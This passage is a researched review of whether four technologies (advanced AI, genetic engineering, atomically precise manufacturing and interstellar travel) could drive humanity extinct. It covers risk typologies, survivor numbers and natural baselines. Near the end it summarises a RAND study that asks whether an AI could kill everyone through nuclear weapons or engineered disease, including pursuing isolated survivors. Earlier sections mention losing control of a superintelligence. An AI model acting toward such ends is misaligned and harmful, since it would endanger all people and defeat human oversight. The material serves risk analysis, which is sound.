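# Artificial intelligence, genetic engineering, atomically precise manufacturing and interstellar travel as possible causes of human extinction

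## What are the four technologies, and what would count as extinction?

Writers on the long-term future often group together artificial intelligence, genetic engineering, atomically precise manufacturing and interstellar travel. They expect the advanced form of each to change human life about as much as the industrial revolution did, and they discuss each as a possible cause of human extinction. Artificial intelligence and genetic engineering exist and are advancing. Atomically precise manufacturing exists only in rudimentary laboratory forms, and the full version may be impossible. Nobody has yet launched a craft on a mission to reach another star.

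### The four technologies

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a family of computing techniques for making machines behave intelligently. Engineers train today's leading systems by feeding a program enormous amounts of text, images or other data while an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers until the program predicts or acts well. These systems write prose and computer code, interpret images, solve mathematical problems and carry out long series of actions on a computer with little supervision. The advanced form, which does not yet exist, would be a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work.

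Genetic engineering is the deliberate alteration of an organism's genes, and it has been routine for decades. Bacteria carrying a human gene make insulin for people with diabetes, farmers grow crops with added resistance to insects, and doctors can treat sickle-cell disease by editing a patient's own blood-forming cells. More advanced forms would let biologists design whole organisms to a specification, or make large inheritable changes to human beings. The product most relevant to extinction is the engineered pathogen, a disease-causing organism that people have altered or designed.

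Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed way to build large objects with every atom placed by design. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s, and older writings often call it molecular nanotechnology. Very small devices would press reactive molecules against a workpiece at chosen points, so that chemical bonds form only there. Enormous numbers of these devices would work in parallel to make something of useful size. So far, researchers can push single atoms across a surface with the tip of a microscope and fold strands of DNA into small shapes, but nobody has built a machine that makes everyday objects this way.

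Interstellar travel means sending a craft, with or without people, to another star. The obstacle is distance, since even the nearest star beyond the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.2 light years away. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is now in interstellar space and moving at roughly 17 kilometres a second. At that speed, a craft would take about 75,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri. The advanced form would be craft that move at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light and, eventually, interstellar settlement, meaning a self-sufficient settlement in another star system.

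### What "transformative" means

The comparison with the industrial revolution comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which explained why the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) meant to make AI a priority. Karnofsky considered the agricultural and industrial revolutions the most significant developments in history, and defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than either. He did not dismiss a third such transition as unprecedented, because both had happened within the last 10,000 years or so, and the second within the last 300.

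Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed test. An AI system would probably qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition. It would also probably qualify if it could perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. A technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, would also qualify if it became the main driver of the transition. None of these criteria requires a machine that is conscious, has emotions or matches people at everything.

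The EA Forum's *Transformative development*, a reference entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, applies the term to any development at least as significant as the two revolutions, not only AI. Karnofsky's list of candidates besides AI includes a far better ability to understand and modify the human body and brain, and radically improved manufacturing, with APM as one possibility. The list understandably omits interstellar travel, since a settlement around another star might change little about life on Earth. The case for calling interstellar travel transformative has to rest on where people could live.

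People tend to take "transformative" to mean something weaker. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Everyday usage probably adds to the confusion, since consultants and governments were already describing AI as transforming finance or American life in 2018, when its effects were far smaller than those of the industrial revolution. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, try to convey the size of the claim by plotting average world economic output and war-making capacity over roughly 4,000 years. Both curves turn sharply upward at the industrial revolution, and no other technological change of the period had so broad an effect on the two measures.

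Economists also use a less demanding term, "general-purpose technology". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, following the economist Richard Lipsey and his co-authors, define it as a technology that starts with much room for improvement and eventually becomes widely used, with many different uses and many spillover effects on other activities. Electricity is the standard example. It changed lighting, factories, communication and medicine, and modern societies could not give it up without great loss of life. But electricity alone did not change the course of civilisation as farming did, or produce a break in measures of human welfare like the one that came with industrialisation.

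Nuclear weapons permanently changed war and diplomacy but had little effect on most of the economy, so they are not a general-purpose technology. To account for such cases, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone separate how broad a change is from how extreme it is. They call a change transformative only if it is practically irreversible, and they distinguish three levels. AI would be "narrowly transformative" if its effect were like that of nuclear weapons on warfare, "transformative" if its effect were like electricity's, and "radically transformative" only if its effect were on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Karnofsky uses "transformative" for the highest of these levels, and his sense is the one that matters for the four technologies.

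Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also raise a difficulty with calling a single technology transformative in this strong sense. Historians do not agree that any one invention, even the steam engine, produced a revolution by itself. Revolutions seem to have come from clusters of inventions together with social changes. AI may avoid this difficulty because it is already a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotics, and genetic engineering is similar.

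Whether a technology is transformative is a separate question from whether it could cause extinction. A technology could remake the economy without threatening anyone's survival. An engineered pathogen could in principle kill a great many people long before biotechnology had transformed the economy.

### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Human extinction is the death of every member of the human species. The collapse of civilisation does not count if anyone survives. This standard is stricter than what people often mean by "the end of the world", and much of the disagreement over these technologies depends on this distinction.

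The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the subject much of its vocabulary and also ranked possible causes of extinction. Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people a risk threatens) and intensity (how badly it would affect each of them). A harm is "endurable" if its victims can recover from it or find a way to live with it, and "terminal" if it kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. The examples in the grid are his.

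| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom is concerned with the bottom right-hand cell, existential risk. He defines this as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An existential catastrophe is the outcome itself, either extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The permanent collapse of civilisation would qualify even if people survived. A global catastrophe does serious harm worldwide, but recovery may be possible. Bostrom classes a world war with conventional weapons as an endurable global risk, but insists that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

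His wording leaves one awkward case. If humans died out but intelligent machines they had built carried on, intelligent life from Earth would have survived, and some people might say that its potential had too. This would still be human extinction, because the species would be gone.

A hypothetical new disease that spreads to every country, in a world of about 8.3 billion people, can show which outcomes would count as extinction and which would not.

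The mildest version is a global catastrophe. It kills 10% of people, about 830 million, which is more than any disaster in recorded history has killed, and leaves some 7.5 billion alive. The Black Death may have killed a similar share of the world's population in the fourteenth century, and the societies it struck recovered.

If the disease killed 99.99% of people, about 830,000 would be left, scattered over the continents, with few of the specialists who keep power stations, farms and hospitals running. This would still not be extinction. Whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on whether the survivors' descendants could rebuild over the following centuries. If they never could, humanity would have lost most of its potential. They might also dwindle and die out, in which case the disease would have caused extinction slowly. Bostrom thought it an open question whether people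 living in stone-age conditions would be any harder to wipe out than other animals.

In the third version everyone dies, and no recovery is possible. The second version has nearly 7.5 billion more deaths than the first. The third has only 830,000 more than the second, but it is the only one that counts as extinction. How much worse that makes it is an ethical question that can't be answered from the definitions.

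### Probability for an event that has never happened

Nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction by counting past cases, as an insurer counts house fires to price its policies. Bostrom argues that an estimate can still be meaningful because the relevant probability is subjective. It expresses how strongly the evidence available at the time supports the belief that something will happen. His example is the first test of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico in July 1945.

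Before the test, some scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion, and so on around the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a description of this as "the ultimate catastrophe", worse than submission to the Nazis.

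Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists had no past explosions to count, but they could use physics to work out whether a bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. For such a fire to spread, each newly heated region of air must gain more energy from fusion than it loses. Hot air loses energy fast because its electrons give off radiation that escapes through the transparent atmosphere. Three scientists from the bomb project set out the calculation in a 1946 report. They found that the losses would always exceed the gains, even if nitrogen reacted far more readily than anyone had reason to think.

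So the atmosphere was never going to burn. Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because people had to decide whether to go ahead before they knew this. The calculation lowered the probability that it was reasonable for them to assign, because it improved their knowledge. Someone who had only heard that very hot nuclei can fuse would have been right to worry more than someone who had worked through the energy balance. A subjective probability can therefore be better or worse founded even if the event never happens.

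The same episode also produced a figure that may mean nothing. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent examined a published interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. According to the interviewer, Compton had resolved to stop if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would give such a number. The 1946 report contains no estimate of the risk and nothing from which to derive one. It leaves open a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and it recommends further work.

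In 2000 Kent put the puzzle, through an intermediary, to Hans Bethe, who had been central to the wartime calculations. Bethe thought that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", that it was far too large, and that the analysis did not permit any meaningful statement about probabilities. The last two opinions are slightly in tension, because calling three in a million far too large is itself a statement about probability. The physics seems to have given Bethe good grounds for judging that the probability was lower than that, but not for giving an exact number.

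Even rough figures can matter a great deal when the stakes are this high. Kent multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. A three-in-a-million chance of killing the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later.

Some risks can be estimated partly from similar events in nature. Kent wrote mainly about a fear, before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, that its collisions might create an exotic form of matter able to consume the Earth. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. One group of physicists used this fact to calculate upper limits on the chance of disaster over ten years of operation, which ranged from one in 100,000 to two in 100 billion depending on the assumptions. Kent objected that nobody had said how far to trust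 those assumptions. Past pandemics offer similar but partial evidence about engineered pathogens. Superintelligence has no natural precedent of this kind, so a probability has to rest mostly on arguments about how such a system would behave, and people who find different arguments convincing will arrive at different numbers.

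## Why are these four grouped together?

Lists of dangerous technologies overlap a good deal, but none of the best-known lists contains exactly these four. The grouping developed over about forty years, as writers added some technologies and lost interest in others.

### How the lists changed

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about APM, but it also has chapters on thinking machines, medicine and the world beyond Earth. Most of it is hopeful. A late chapter, "Engines of Destruction", discusses the dangers, and later writers on nanotechnology drew on it.

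A similar set of technologies came to be grouped as threats when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in the magazine *Wired* (Joy, 2000). He warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could make humans an endangered species. By robotics he meant machines intelligent enough to do everything people do, so his three technologies correspond closely to genetic engineering, APM and AI.

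Joy had two main reasons for grouping them together. The first was that their products could copy themselves: "A bomb is blown up only once—but one bot can become many". The second was that he expected individuals or small groups to be able to misuse the technologies without rare materials or large facilities, and misuse might take little besides knowledge. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large. Joy also thought the new technologies were harder to police, because companies were developing them for ordinary commercial uses.

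His timing was partly wrong. After talking with physicists, he had thought nanotechnology might never work, but he changed his mind in 1999 when he heard that circuits made from single molecules had become practical. He then thought the breakthrough to atom-by-atom assembly was quite likely within 20 years, but it still hasn't happened.

Two years after Joy's essay, Bostrom ranked eleven possible causes of sudden extinction, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, above nuclear war. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, a genetically engineered pathogen fifth and an accident with nanotechnology sixth. Bostrom offered this order only as a basis for discussion. Interstellar travel appears only under slower disasters, in a race to colonise space that would be won by those who put all their resources into sending out more craft.

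Bostrom put nanotechnology first because of the replicator, a machine that makes copies of itself from materials around it. He thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, and hard to regulate because production would not need rare isotopes or conspicuous factories. He feared that even if there were good defences against terrorists, states could enter an arms race in which each had reason to strike first.

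In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave more attention to biology and to the harm one person with laboratory skills might do out of malice or by mistake. The ranking of these risks had changed a great deal by 2020, when Toby Ord's *The Precipice* put AI first, well ahead of engineered pandemics, and gave nanotechnology only a short passage among other future risks.

### Why nanotechnology fell and AI rose

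MichaelA (2020) observed in *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, an EA Forum post, that nanotechnology had been among the most prominent existential risks until about 2010 but had been discussed less since. The decline puzzled MichaelA because the few published numerical estimates still suggested that the risk might be one of the largest, and hardly anyone had publicly explained the change.

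Part of the explanation is probably in a 2015 review by Open Philanthropy, which MichaelA summarised. The reviewers found little consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing (APM) was feasible, or on when it might be developed. Their interviewees thought a sudden increase in dangerous capabilities was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone following the field closely, unless the work was done in secret. If there will be plenty of warning, there is less reason to work on the problem now. However, the reviewers listed the amount of warning as a question for further investigation. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also said the problem was less urgent because little money was going into making APM work.

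AI gained attention for nearly the opposite reason. From about 2012 AI systems improved visibly from year to year, and investment grew with them. Some people also moved from nanotechnology to AI. A reader commenting on MichaelA's post in 2021 pointed out that Drexler himself was by then working on AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Nanotechnology was still discussed, but as a tool that a powerful AI system might use. These explanations are reasons to pay less attention to APM for now, but they don't imply that it would be less dangerous than Bostrom feared if somebody built it.

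### Five features in common

The case for grouping these technologies rests on five features. First, each has uses in many fields. This makes the benefits large but the dangers hard to separate from them, because hospitals, factories and armies can all use the same knowledge. Joy added that the danger can build up through small advances, each sensible by itself.

Self-copying is the feature Joy stressed most. After 33 doublings, a single copy becomes more than eight billion, about one for every person alive. Growth slows when a virus runs out of people to infect or a machine runs out of materials, but the person who releases the first copy does not have to pay for the others.

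The falling cost of access matters because more people could then cause a disaster. Governments have a lot to lose, and few of them want to destroy the world. But if millions of people had the means, a few might want to.

The fourth feature is the offence-defence balance, or how hard it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. If defences stop 99.9% of attempts to release a deadly pathogen, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. With ordinary bombs, the same defences would allow about one explosion on average, whereas a pathogen that spreads from person to person might need only one release to reach every country. Cheap access raises the number of attempts and self-copying raises the damage from each success, so the features make one another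 worse.

It is less clear whether attack has the advantage. Bostrom was fairly confident that it does with replicators but more cautious about biology, since genetic medicine will also produce better vaccines and cures. As a worrying example, he cited a mousepox virus that Australian researchers had modified while trying to make a contraceptive for mice. It killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and about half of the vaccinated ones.

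Joy was more pessimistic, expecting the side effects of any defensive shield to be at least as dangerous as the technology it guarded against. Drexler had proposed an "active shield", a sort of immune system for the living world that would attack escaped replicators, and Joy feared that it would attack the living world itself. That worry may be fair for Drexler's shield, but it is too sweeping for defence in general, since vaccination ended smallpox without creating anything comparably dangerous.

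The last feature is that nobody can learn from a mistake that causes extinction. People made cars, reactors and aircraft safer by studying accidents, but Bostrom argues that this approach is useless for a disaster that leaves no survivors. Precautions therefore have to be taken in advance. Markets will probably supply too little protection against extinction, because it benefits everyone in the world, including people who pay nothing towards it.

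### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a more careful account of how technology could leave civilisation vulnerable. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than good policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

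In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to make an atomic bomb. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have tried to keep the easy method secret. But to persuade his colleagues to stay silent he would have had to explain the danger, and others would have found the method anyway. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass. Before long, extortionists, fanatics and people who were just curious would have destroyed many cities.

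The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three things characterise this condition:

1. States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
2. Countries have no reliable way to solve problems that require worldwide cooperation, especially where national security is at stake.
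3. People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom then distinguishes four ways a technology could cause catastrophe because of these weaknesses. In what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, such as "easy nukes", mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. How much harm each attack does matters as much as how easy it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a sufficiently deadly pathogen, a single release could kill billions.

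A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors a reason to cause the destruction. During the Cold War, submarines carrying nuclear missiles made a surprise attack less attractive, since the victim could still retaliate. If submarines had been easy to track, each side might have felt safer striking first. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each do a little damage, and the total is devastating. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions from cars and factories would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.

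The remaining kind, Type-0, is an accident that would happen even to well-coordinated people, because the technology carries a risk they have not noticed. Scientists were right that the first atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but they badly underestimated the yield of a later bomb, tested in 1954 as Castle Bravo. They calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15, because a form of lithium they had expected to contribute nothing supplied much of the energy.

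Engineered pathogens fit Type-1 best, and an arms race based on atomically precise manufacturing would be Type-2a. AI is harder to place. Companies or countries competing to build a superintelligence may accept a risk to everyone else because each fears that a rival will build one first, which resembles Type-2a. A system that its makers wrongly believed to be safe would be closer to Type-0.

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or something equally bad, such as world output falling by more than half for over a decade. A separate version of the hypothesis concerns existential catastrophe. It needs a stronger argument, because a technology could kill far more than 15% of people and still leave survivors.

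A world with a black ball in the urn could still protect itself by restricting technology, changing the range of human motives, policing people far more effectively or governing itself globally. Bostrom sees limited promise in the first two. The other two have obvious dangers, including surveillance on a scale no society has known. He also allows that a vulnerability can disappear if someone invents an affordable defence. The urn metaphor is a little misleading here, since a later draw can change how dangerous an earlier one is.

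### How well the four fit

The table compares the advanced forms of the four technologies on the five features. Several entries are judgements that specialists would dispute.

| Feature | AI | Genetic engineering | APM | Interstellar travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in many fields | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it works | Few |
| Products that copy or spread themselves | Yes, as software | Yes, as organisms | Possible, if someone designs them to | Possible, as self-copying probes |
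| Falling cost of access | Cheap to copy, very costly to develop | Yes | Expected, but untested | No |
| Attack easier than defence | Disputed | Plausible for pathogens | Plausible for replicators | Unclear |
| No chance to learn from a fatal error | Yes, if control over a superintelligence is lost | Yes, for a pathogen that could kill everyone | Yes, for uncontained replicators | Doubtful, if distant settlements survive |

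Genetic engineering fits the group best, because it already exists and its products are alive. Atomically precise manufacturing fits well in theory, but everything that qualifies it depends on a machine that nobody has built. AI is harder to place, because only a few organisations can afford to train the most capable systems, while copying a trained program costs very little.

The last row is a weaker reason for the grouping than the others. People get no second attempt after anything that kills everyone, so the row applies to an asteroid as much as to a superintelligence.

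Interstellar travel fits the group least well because it would be extremely expensive, it has few uses outside its own field, and writers usually present space settlement as protection against extinction. Rees saw self-sufficient communities away from Earth as insurance for the species. Joy reported that some serious people already wanted to colonise the galaxy with self-replicating probes that would spread from star to star. He doubted this would be much of an escape, since most people would stay behind and the travellers might take their problems with them. Interstellar travel belongs in the group mainly because it could transform where people live, and its dangers have to be argued separately.

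### Nuclear weapons, geoengineering and a rival list

The group leaves out nuclear weapons, although they exist in large numbers and Bostrom ranked them second in 2002. They mostly lack the features that unite the four, because they do not copy themselves, they need scarce materials and large facilities, and they have changed war much more than the rest of life. Their omission makes sense in a list of technologies that could transform civilisation, but a list of the things most likely to destroy it would have a serious gap without them.

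Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, comes closer to belonging in this group. A single country might be able to cool the whole planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, so a few people could make a decision that affects everyone. But geoengineering has one main purpose and does not spread by itself, and it is hard to say how a mistake would kill everyone.

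One historian proposes a different list of four, made up of fossil fuels, nuclear technology, synthetic biology (the design of new organisms) and AI, on the grounds that all four can grow exponentially and escape control, that each could plausibly kill a great many people within a century, and that people can do something about it. Only AI and biology appear on both lists. The historian omits nanotechnology, saying that experts have dismissed runaway replicators as vanishingly improbable or impossible. Open Philanthropy's reviewers were less certain, and the objection applies better to an accident than to a deliberately designed weapon.

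Exponential growth is also only a loose description of what all four have in common. A nuclear chain reaction doubles at each step but ends within microseconds, once it has used up its fuel or blown it apart. Fossil fuel use grew because people chose to burn more. Neither is much like an organism that multiplies without further help. The stronger reason for the rival list is that it concentrates on dangers that are already here or fairly close, so someone deciding what to regulate this decade would probably find it more useful than a list that includes interstellar travel.

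### Who draws up the lists

A small number of people have shaped most of these lists, and some critics think those people's values influenced what the lists include. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. This approach defines such risks by the loss of very large amounts of future value, so it depends on contested ethical views, including longtermism and transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits). The paper also argues that most people do not share these values, and that the approach suits elites who are contributing to the danger.

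In an earlier version of the paper, from December 2021, Cremer and Kemp calculated that Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI (not all of it about existential risk), $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, founded Open Philanthropy. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy, as well as money from Elon Musk.

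The history supports part of this criticism. Beard and Torres's *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* divides the field into three waves and describes the first as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. The early lists were also not independent. Joy drew on Drexler and on two other enthusiasts for technology, Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, and Bostrom took over Drexler's idea of an active shield. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same list separately.

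Funding cannot explain where the grouping came from, because Drexler, Joy and Bostrom all wrote before Open Philanthropy existed. Not every author hoped for a technological utopia, either, since Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Funding could still have affected which risks later researchers studied. AI and biology received large sums while APM was neglected, which is at least consistent with that.

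Defenders of the field also reply that people with different ethical views can reasonably specialise in different problems, so a field can do useful work without representing everybody's values. Some answer the complaint about democracy by pointing out that people not yet born have no vote, so a policy that considers only present preferences leaves them out. But at least one sympathetic reader conceded that the dominant approach treats technological development as more inevitable than it is. This is a weakness in a list of future technologies, because some of them may arrive only if people choose to fund them.

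Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the ethics of extinction from the study of how extinction could happen, and to make the field more diverse and its policy recommendations more democratic. The separation seems workable for these four technologies. For example, whether a pathogen could reach every inhabited island depends on biology and geography, whether or not the researcher is a transhumanist.

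## How hard would it be to kill every human being?

The world's 8.3 billion people live on every continent and in nearly every climate, and they can adapt when conditions change. According to Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, extinction would therefore require something that killed virtually everyone in all these environments and left any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat, or fail to respond to it, in time.

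### How many survivors would be enough?

In the earlier example, a disease that killed 99.99% of people left roughly 800,000 survivors. Each additional nine in the percentage divides that number by ten, so 99.9999% leaves about 8,000 people and 99.999999% about 80. The expected number of survivors falls below one only at around 99.99999999%.

It also matters where the survivors are. If deaths were spread evenly, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor, who might never meet anyone else. If the disaster killed everyone except people on some islands and in remote valleys, the 800,000 survivors would still be living in working communities, and their prospects would be much better.

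A "minimum viable population" is the smallest population that has a given chance of lasting for a given time. Small populations are vulnerable to bad luck, such as a few poor harvests in a row. They also lose genetic diversity, because relatives have children together and useful gene variants disappear by chance.

According to a common rule of thumb, which the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed in 1980, a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harm from inbreeding in the short term and at least 500 to stay able to adapt in the long term. Effective size is roughly the number of individuals who pass on their genes, and it is usually much smaller than the number alive. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites a suggestion that the actual population should be five to ten times the effective size, so an effective size of 500 would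 require 2,500 to 5,000 individuals. It also cites estimates of the minimum viable size of 102 vertebrate populations, with a median of 5,816 adults. According to *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, some biologists want to double both of Franklin's thresholds, while others consider them adequate.

People can plan marriages and store food, so they might manage with fewer. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, suggests in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Some simulations give much lower numbers, mostly because their conditions for survival are easier to meet. Salotti's *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020) cites one in which a group of more than 98 people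 could reasonably survive, but that simulation covered genetics, not whether so few people could do all the necessary work. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* (2024) mentions a minimum of 22 for a colony on Mars, from a simulation that only required the colony to keep at least ten people for 28 years.

The Mlabri, a hunter-gatherer people of Southeast Asia, may have started as a very small group. *Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group* reports no variation in the DNA that Mlabri children inherit only from their mothers. It estimates that the most probable number of founding women was one, although the evidence is weaker if the group began long ago. The Mlabri had neighbours, so their case does not show whether such a small group could survive alone, but it suggests that a few thousand people is not a strict minimum.

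Isolated groups matter because a disaster may miss some of them. Suppose 100 groups survived the initial disaster and each had a 5% chance of lasting. If their fates were independent, the chance that all of them would die out would be 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. An extinction scenario therefore needs something that links their fates, such as a change to the whole planet or an enemy that looks for survivors.

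*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on which places would cope best with nuclear war, asteroids, large eruptions, pandemics and widespread infrastructure failures. It found no place resilient to all of them. Isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralised systems helped most often, and Australia did well against the widest range of disasters. These advantages can conflict, since an island can close its borders to a disease but may need imported fuel and machinery. However, the review assessed whether a society could keep its essential functions going, which is a higher standard than the survival of the species, since a few thousand people might survive in a place whose society had failed.

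### The natural baseline

Humans have survived asteroids, eruptions and disease for a very long time. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that record to put an upper bound on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes, including unidentified ones. They assumed that the yearly extinction rate, μ, is constant, so the probability of surviving t years is e<sup>−μt</sup>.

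Our long survival would be unlikely if the yearly risk of extinction were high. At a risk of about 1 in 14,000, *Homo sapiens* would have had roughly one chance in a million of lasting its 200,000 years or more. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten. The genus *Homo*, which includes extinct relatives such as *Homo erectus*, goes back about two million years, so its record lowers the upper limit on the yearly risk.

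| Record of survival | Yearly risk that would give a 1 in 10 chance of lasting so long | Yearly risk that would give a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, with older fossils, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The best-known of these figures is 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues present it as a likely upper limit, and the true risk could be much lower. It is also the least secure limit in the table, for two reasons. If the risk were that high, the genus Homo would still have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long, which is not very rare. The limit is also based on the survival of the whole genus, which needs only one surviving species, and every human species except ours has died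 out.

One problem with the method is that only survivors can study their own past, so they will find a record of survival however dangerous that past was. To test how much this matters, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed that early humans had to reach some further stage, such as language or science, before they could examine the record. If extinction had been very likely, any survivors would have reached that stage unusually early. For example, if the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000 and the stage normally took a million years to reach, typical survivors would reach it after about 1,000 years and see a much shorter record than ours. In the simplest version of the model, correcting for this effect raises the limits by less than a factor of two.

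The correction can be much larger if the stage always takes the same very long time, because then nobody could have reached it early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

They also checked their limits against the frequency of natural disasters. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike about once in six million years, and the volcanic events that scientists link to mass extinctions happen every 20 to 30 million years. Some very large eruptions may occur as often as every 17,000 years. But people survived the most severe eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago, so frequent eruptions do not imply a high risk of extinction.

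According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the risk researcher Seth Baum argues that the estimate ignores how these old hazards might interact with the fragilities of modern civilisation. Stone Age people did not need electricity, factory-made fertiliser or food from another continent. An eruption they could have survived might now disrupt all of these at once. This is a good reason not to use the natural baseline to estimate the risk of collapse. The objection is weaker for extinction, because the failure of modern systems would also have to kill the people who depend on them least.

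Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions could make natural hazards worse. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government might mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. But for natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have made the old risk at least 14 times higher, or 870 times higher under the most optimistic limit.

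The long record gives no such reassurance about dangers that people have created. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times the highest limit in the table. The one in 1,000 is only an assumption, but the calculation shows how a human-made risk could be far above the natural baseline even if nearly every such war left survivors.

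### The RAND study

Vermeer, together with an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, investigated whether an AI system could overcome the obstacles to killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tested it by trying to find one. They considered nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate.

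They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched every warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in all, some people would probably survive. People are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

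The team was less sure about engineered disease. They could not determine whether it was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. The main obstacle to killing everyone this way was that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, so an AI would have to take further action to reach them.

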